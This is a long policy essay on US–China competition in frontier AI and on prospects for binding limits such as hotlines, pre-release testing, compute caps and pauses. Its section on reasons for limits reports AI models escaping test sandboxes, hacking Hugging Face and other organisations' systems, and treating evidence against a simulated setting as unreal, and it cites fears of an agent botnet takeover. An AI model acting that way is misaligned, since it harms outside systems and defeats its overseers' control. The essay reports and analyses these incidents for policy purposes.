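# The US–China race in frontier AI and the prospects for binding international limits

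## What would a binding limit on frontier AI be?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Many researchers, and lately some of the companies, want governments to agree on limits on how developers build these models or how people use them. Such a limit is binding if a state is legally obliged to keep it.

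### How a frontier model is made

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs that skilled people combine to make a model. Data is the raw material, much of it text and images from the internet. Algorithms are the procedures that turn the data into a working model. Compute is the computing capacity, provided by chips and the data centres that run them, on which everything else depends.

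During training, the chips adjust the model's "weights", the numbers (hundreds of billions or more) that determine how it behaves. Engineers measure the work in floating point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving science problems or writing code, and receives rewards for good results. No programmer writes the finished behaviour line by line, so developers find out what a model can do largely by testing it. An inspector checking compliance with any agreement therefore cannot determine a model's abilities from its design.

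Chips are the easiest input for governments to control. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons: large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity; sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects; computing power is easy to count; and very few firms make the chips. Data, algorithms and finished models, by contrast, are easy to copy. The spending is also hard to hide. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic, an American developer, paid almost $10 billion for computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

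The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Nvidia designs most of their chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out data centres. In China the best-known developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and Huawei designs the leading domestic chips. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Nobody can recall such an "open-weight" model once it is published, so a limit that applies only after publication comes too late.

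### Why some people want limits

One reason to limit frontier AI is the risk of misuse. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) warns of cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and of individuals who could use AI to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

A second reason is that people may lose control of the models themselves, as two disclosures in July 2026 illustrated. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI (2026) later added that one of the models was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release and had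 since deactivated. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to get past the barrier around them. Anthropic's models met no such barrier, because someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open in an outside firm's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the company's preliminary view that both the mistake and the models were at fault. Testers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and the models may have explained away evidence to the contrary. They were also willing to do harm to solve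 a narrow exercise, which is good evidence of recklessness but weaker evidence for the larger fear that a model will pursue lasting aims of its own against its makers.

The speed of progress is a third reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. AI now does part of the work of building AI. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, though volume of code is a loose measure of research progress. The same document defines "recursive self-improvement" as the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people, and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support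 international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier", but they did not specify how.

Part of the signatories' concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all domains. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to make such a system safe and that human extinction is a plausible result. Experts are divided. The paper cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues also concede that a halt would have drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI and the loss of the American lead.

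The word "superintelligence" has recently acquired another meaning in Washington. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). An American official who speaks of SI may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. Some agencies still use the old term, and developers typically reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

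### Kinds of limit, from the least to the most demanding

**Incident warnings** would require the least of states. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone", a channel on which Washington and Beijing would tell each other about urgent safety problems as they arise. It would cover events like the attack on Hugging Face. Each state could still build whatever it liked, but would give up some secrecy and perhaps face some embarrassment.

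**Testing before release** goes further, since a government can delay or refuse a product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model improves their success rate. Some developers have published frameworks that specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards.

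The United States already has something close to compulsory review, which the Center for American Progress describes as a secret, de facto licensing system. In 2026 the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models. The July incidents showed that it also fails to cover models that do damage inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's prototype did, because its rules apply to release.

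**Bans on particular uses** restrict what people do with a model rather than the model itself. A treaty could, for example, forbid states to let AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision, but they did so in a statement, not a treaty. A state gives up little by accepting a ban on a use it does not want. Compliance is difficult to check, however, because the same chips and the same model can serve for both permitted and forbidden work.

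**Caps on compute** restrict development itself. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Their cap is low by current standards. By the estimates they use, training took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

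Compute, however, is an imperfect guide to capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and McCandlish credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms. A legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, which Anthropic had earlier supported as a starting point for regulation in California, could miss such models, and the company now recommends 10<sup>25</sup>. Lowering the threshold only postpones the problem, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into algorithms, which intrudes much more on scientific work than counting chips does.

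OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on how well a pretrained model predicts text, and cross each limit only when they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomed the idea but pointed out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models considerably more capable.

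**A pause**, the most demanding limit, would halt the development of more capable models for a fixed time or until conditions are met. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. Such conditions set no end date, and Scher and colleagues think meeting them could take decades.

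Companies' self-imposed pauses have been far narrower. After the July incidents, Anthropic suspended cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and held back the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, then resumed most of this work. The company distinguishes such decisions from pacing development across the whole field, which it says requires coordination between government and industry and should be verifiable.

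### What makes a limit binding

Each of these limits could take a weak or a strong legal form. Two governments could set up a hotline by treaty, or announce a pause in a press release that doesn't legally bind them.

A **treaty** binds a state because the state has consented to it under international law, usually by signing and then ratifying it. Whether a document is binding depends more on whether the parties intended to create legal obligations than on its title. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith and bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. In the United States a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, though presidents also conclude binding executive agreements without that vote.

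A binding limit on frontier AI would be a legal obligation, though no court or police force could make the United States or China comply. Many treaties also allow withdrawal; a party can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, on three months' notice. A legal obligation still sets an agreed standard of conduct and, if one side commits a serious breach, gives the other lawful grounds to suspend its own performance. Those grounds are of little use unless the other side can discover the breach. A large part of any serious proposal is therefore verification, meaning how each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement.

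A **political declaration** records what governments believe or intend. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons is an example, and a later president could abandon it without breaking the law. A **dialogue** commits the participants only to talk. The Center for American Progress wanted an ambitious agenda for the US–China talks on AI planned for September 2026, but advised against expecting a treaty from them.

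A **company's voluntary promise** does not bind any state. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six firms made commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to give these commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). That would bind the companies under American law, but China would still have no right to complain if Washington later relaxed the rules. An international limit has to provide that right.

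### Why the United States and China matter most

Chatham House, a London policy institute, judges the United States and China to be far ahead of the rest of the world in AI development and notes that together they outspend everyone else. It puts expected Chinese investment for 2025 at $98 billion and reported US private investment at $110 billion. These figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different things.

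Neither country can impose a lasting limit alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are rough, but they show that an agreement between the two could give them time to bring in other states. Some of those states, most importantly Taiwan, control essential parts of the supply chain, but none could hold back frontier development if both the United States and China continued it.

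Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both governments at present. The United States sees no reason to accept international constraints on an industry it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. The Center for American Progress is more hopeful because it thinks a shared fear of losing control could bring the two sides to serious talks even without mutual trust. They disagree about what terms, if any, would lead both countries to accept a binding limit on frontier AI while they compete, which is a question of both strategy and fairness.

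## How far ahead is the United States?

The limits each country will accept depend partly on how far apart the two are. The United States has at least seven times as much installed compute as China, but its best models are only about six to nine months ahead. No comparable figure exists for the use of AI across the economy, where the evidence is thin and mixed.

### Installed compute

Analysts usually measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", or multiples of the output of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs at about 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5, so simply counting chips would overstate China's computing power relative to that of the United States.

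Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips it makes itself. The estimate is based mainly on customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late manufacturing step. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) adds that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

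Other published ratios are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine times.

Customs records show where chips go but not who uses them, and Chinese companies also rent computing power from data centres abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this remote access at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The true figure could be very different, because cloud providers do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million.

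ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the country's total. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and reached 2.8 million. The second analyst admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

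Single sites are easier to measure. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. The type, size and number of those units indicate how much heat a building can shed, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. Blurred fans and a plume of water vapour suggested which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

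China's Horinger data centre has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites reviewed in depth, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap at Horinger is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 1.7 times its August 2026 level. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow sixfold over the same 18 months. China is also building elsewhere, so one campus is a poor guide to national growth, but the supply of domestic chips limits all of its sites.

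In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, those advantages would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output unless it obtains foreign memory.

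### Model capability

Researchers measure the gap between models in months. They take the follower's best current model, score it on a set of tests, and look up when one of the leader's models first reached the same score.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity tests was GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This is the most transparent of the recent estimates, but it is only a proxy for the gap between the two countries because it covers a single field and compares open models with closed ones.

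Broader estimates come with less explanation. Wang says that American laboratories lead by six to nine months but gives no method. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the lag at "several months or more" and finds the American lead consistent across mathematics, coding and long tasks. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes the lead as growing from between three and six months to nine. Both attribute the change to new American restrictions, which are too recent to have had much measurable effect, so the nine-month figure is better read as a prediction.

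These figures are based only on models that outsiders can test. The unreleased OpenAI prototype involved in the July incident suggests that the most capable models are not public. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but they tend to publish their weights, which makes it less likely that they are holding back many.

A lag in months differs from catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. The lag measures how long the leader took to get there from the follower's present level, and the follower might take more or less time.

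### Use across the economy

A country could have the best models and still gain less from them than a rival whose factories and offices adopt AI faster. The United States is well ahead in revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. However, revenue is a poor measure of use when Chinese firms give their models away.

Many of these free Chinese models run on American hardware. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that the infrastructure behind the American lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Running a Chinese model on American chips therefore adds to the American position if the measure is hardware and cloud use, and to the Chinese position if the measure is model adoption.

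China's prospects look better in robotics and manufacturing. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou 2026) reports a favourable American assessment of Chinese AI in the physical world. A single survey cannot settle which economy makes better use of AI, and nobody seems to have produced a national figure as reliable as those for chips.

### Why a large compute lead yields a small lead in models

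China has about a tenth of the world's compute, but it can still concentrate enough of that on a few models to make them competitive. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls therefore affect an entire AI ecosystem more than they affect any individual training run.

On paper, the chips at Horinger can perform 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> eight-bit operations a second. A training run at a third of that speed would complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three weeks. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. This calculation favors Huawei because it assumes that chips in separate buildings work together smoothly and that eight-bit arithmetic suffices throughout. It also leaves out the compute a laboratory needs for experiments and for serving customers, where a shortage hurts more.

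American compute is divided among several competing companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, compared with a national ratio of nine to one. That advantage may speed up research only 1.9-fold, because researchers cannot split every problem into experiments that run at the same time.

Compute matters more directly once companies deploy their models. Parrack argues that if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies to work in the economy or the armed forces. A country with a small lead in model quality could therefore have a large lead in what it can do with its models.

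### How a follower narrows the gap

Chinese laboratories do much of the work themselves, and their research increasingly includes running models on domestic chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Running a finished model is easier than training one because it needs fewer chips working in close coordination. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have also begun to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

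Open publication helps developers who are behind, whichever country they are in, because papers describe new methods and open-weight models give them a working system to study and adapt. American companies can learn from the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish. Chinese developers have less to copy directly from the leading American firms, which keep most of their weights private.

Chinese developers can copy an American model's behaviour through a technique called distillation. A developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model, records the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The new model gains some of the rival model's abilities without its developer having to work out how the rival produced them. Distillation is hard to prevent because AI companies earn their money by selling answers to the public. Anthropic argues that China will stay near the frontier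 in 2028 unless Washington restricts both distillation and access to compute. Anthropic has an interest in such restrictions because its own models are among those that rivals would distil. Distillation works only on models a rival can query, so by itself it is more useful for staying close to the leader than for overtaking it.

Theft could close the gap more abruptly. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that American AI developers have little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage, and that China also recruits people with specialised knowledge. Parrack considers the American lead unreliable because a rival that stole model weights or algorithmic secrets could close most of the gap overnight.

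Smuggling brings in chips that Chinese companies cannot buy legally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate draws partly on indictments and press reports, and trade statistics offer some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which the smuggling estimate does not include. According to Parekh, Washington and the American laboratories moved in November 2026 to block smuggling, foreign rental and distillation at the same time.

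### What better algorithms can make up for

A follower short of chips can also try to do more with each one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which puts models and tests on a common scale, estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about sixfold a year. A year later, Kaplan, who had access to Anthropic's internal figures, said that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities.

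Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. If its algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the time *t* it needs to make up for the missing chips satisfies 6<sup>*t*</sup> = 10, so

*t* = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

After about 15 months, the follower could do with its original chips what the leader can do today. That doesn't predict when China will catch up, because the leader improves too. If both sides' algorithms improve sixfold a year, the leader's models will also gain the equivalent of ten times as much compute in those 15 months, and the leader will still have a ten-to-one advantage.

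The calculation describes a persistent lag, which shortens if the follower's stock of chips is also growing. If that stock grew at the worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, hardware and algorithms together would multiply the follower's effective compute by about 20 each year.

| Follower's deficit in compute | Lag with better algorithms alone | Lag if its compute also grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
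| 3.5-fold (one laboratory against another, per Parrack) | 8 months | 5 months |
| 7-fold | 13 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 15 months | 9 months |

The right-hand column is close to the lags analysts report, but the match is weak evidence. Chinese compute may be growing more slowly than the world's, and the calculation leaves out everything a follower copies. It also assumes that algorithms improve regardless of hardware. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories discover better methods by running experiments. The country with more chips may therefore improve its algorithms faster, and the gap could widen.

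### Why the size of the lead matters in bargaining

Parrack argues that, given its lead in compute, the United States could slow its AI research without losing its advantage. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times China's 0.5. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, from the conservative think tank AEI, also concludes that the United States could stay ahead, but recommends that Washington secure matching restraint from China.

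A negotiator who judges the lead by models will be more anxious, since a pause of six to nine months by the United States alone could erase it. The choice of measure matters just as much to China, because freezing each country's compute at its present level would lock in a Chinese disadvantage of at least seven to one, while a common ceiling on capability would let Chinese developers catch up by reaching it.

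Uncertainty about the size of the American lead makes an agreement harder to reach, even if both governments want one. Each can choose the estimate that suits it, and neither can easily prove the other wrong without revealing unreleased models or the location of its chips. The Americans may suspect that China has far more compute than it admits. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how Chinese companies use American compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers. The Chinese do not know how capable the best unreleased American models are, so they cannot tell how large a lead a pause would preserve.

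## Is either government willing to slow down?

In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies publicly asked for slower development of frontier models. President Trump rejected the proposal within a day or so, and Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back. But both governments already restrict some models at home, and they differ on what international cooperation is for.

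### The exchange of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began the exchange on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted to slow down because AI progress had accelerated since the summer and because of the July attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He presented this as a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

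Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access an employee has, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

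According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei also warned in the essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, but wrote that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

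Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, said they agreed with Amodei. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists leaders at Google as supporters of a coordinated slowdown.

On 13 September, Trump responded to calls for an AI slowdown by telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that European governments also refused to consider halting AI.

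China's foreign ministry was more guarded. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo called for "open and inclusive" development but did not say whether China would accept a slower pace. A Bloomberg journalist asked for more detail and for China's view of the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. According to Sina, Guo said in the ministry's second reply that China had taken note of the remarks by people in the American industry.

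The state-run Global Times was much harsher. Its editorial dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to the Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

Some reports say China's commerce ministry also rebuked Amodei's essay, but the ministry seems to have been responding to an earlier American accusation. Stan quotes it as calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The ministry used nearly the same words in a statement on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay. It was replying to three American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use. It offered constructive talks on AI risks on the basis of equality, and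 threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

### Why the essay supported two readings

Amodei's demands are consistent given his premises. He hopes slowing down will gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. That is longer than the current American lead, so if only American companies slowed down, a Chinese company might reach those levels first. The United States can avoid that by persuading China to slow down too, or by lengthening its own lead beforehand. Amodei wants to try both, using chip restrictions to lengthen the lead.

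The same plan looks less cooperative from Beijing. American companies and their allies would take the first two steps without China. The chip restrictions would apply whether or not China cooperated, so they would harm China before any negotiation began and weaken its bargaining position. A wider gap was also an explicit aim. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint from the Global Times, quotes Amodei as hoping to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while restricting its chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institution, asked in comments to the Associated Press: if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while limiting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation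 look like?"

Critics in both countries also suspected a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-weight models, which tighter restrictions would weaken. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. The company stands to gain from some of what Amodei proposed, but it would also have to let in outside evaluators and accept limits on its own progress, which suggests that sales are not its only motive.

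Amodei has been open about his views on China. He told CBS News that he held "a hawkish position" (Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*), and Anthropic had already argued that democracies "must lead" in AI. In November, he again asked for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The Global Times was therefore right that he wants to contain Chinese AI, but it had much less evidence that his concern about safety was a disguise.

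### What Washington wants

Trump's refusal fit his policy since returning to office. On 20 January 2025 he revoked President Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Three days later he made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to find and remove rules that stood in the way. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

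The administration set out its full strategy in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. Winning in this sense means that other countries build on American chips and models, which does not require building superintelligence first.

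Most of the plan's measures serve that aim. The administration proposed to cut regulation, speed up permits for data centres, steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules and sell complete packages of American technology to allies. It also wanted tighter enforcement of export controls against rivals. Safety is a smaller part of the plan, which calls for federal testing of frontier models for national-security risks and for research into how models work internally and how people can keep control of them.

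The Trump administration's AI plan criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome rules and for giving Chinese companies influence over standards. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". But a day earlier Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons. His government objected to foreign authority over American AI, which leaves room for narrower agreements on weapons.

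In 2026 the administration moved further towards oversight than its own documents suggest. It reviewed models before release, signed the voluntary safety standards with company heads about two weeks after Trump refused a slowdown, and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. These measures concern safeguards, release or information, and none caps how capable an American company may make its models.

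### What Beijing wants

China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared. The two governments use the word "governance" differently, and Washington mostly uses it to mean regulation by foreigners. The Chinese plan covers safety testing, sharing information about threats and emergency response, but also data centres, open-source software, energy use and help for developing countries. In this view, a poor country's lack of access to AI is as much a governance problem as a dangerous model. The plan treats the United Nations as the main forum.

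At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would promote joint innovation, narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate national rules. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again that November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. WAICO would give China a leading role in AI diplomacy and offer developing countries technology that Washington might withhold. The proposal included no limits on capability or compute and no laboratory inspections, so a state could join without slowing down.

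At home, China regulates AI services more heavily than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a text or image generator capable of influencing opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. It must also keep forbidden political content out of the answers. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated material. The 2023 rules show that Beijing is willing to delay a product, especially for political reasons. But they exempt research and development as long as the company does not offer the result to the public, so they are little evidence of whether Beijing would restrict training.

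Some Chinese officials take the larger dangers of AI seriously. In September 2025 a state standards body issued a safety framework that lists loss of human control over AI as a risk. A year later the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, ABC News reported. The framework is guidance rather than law, and the minister did not propose slowing development.

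China's economic plans emphasise using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It aims for AI agents and devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Two months later the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 economic plan called for seizing the "commanding heights" of AI in industrial applications. A ceiling on the most capable models need not interfere with these targets, since factories and hospitals can keep adopting existing models. Restrictions on chips, however, could make the targets much harder to meet.

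### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American opponents of a slowdown often assume that China would use the time to build superintelligence first. Chinese companies are competing to keep up with American ones, but the argument depends on a stronger claim, that the Chinese state is determined to reach superintelligence before the United States and would refuse or break any agreement that prevented it.

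Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, disputes that the US and China are in a single race. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he describes a common belief among American policymakers and think tanks that the first country to reach something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, will gain a lasting strategic advantage. That belief originated in the US and has shaped its export controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a guest on The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, also finds it hard to speak of a race because the two countries want such different things from AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, writing in October 2026, are also sceptical of the idea of a single race.

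China's published plans support the sceptics. If the leadership thought superintelligence would be decisive, it would probably concentrate the country's scarce chips in one or two laboratories and keep the results secret. Instead, several companies compete for chips, the state sets targets for adoption, and developers give away the weights of some of their best models. This evidence is not conclusive. A company that is behind gains customers and outside help by publishing its weights, and it might stop if it took the lead. The published plans also would not mention a secret programme.

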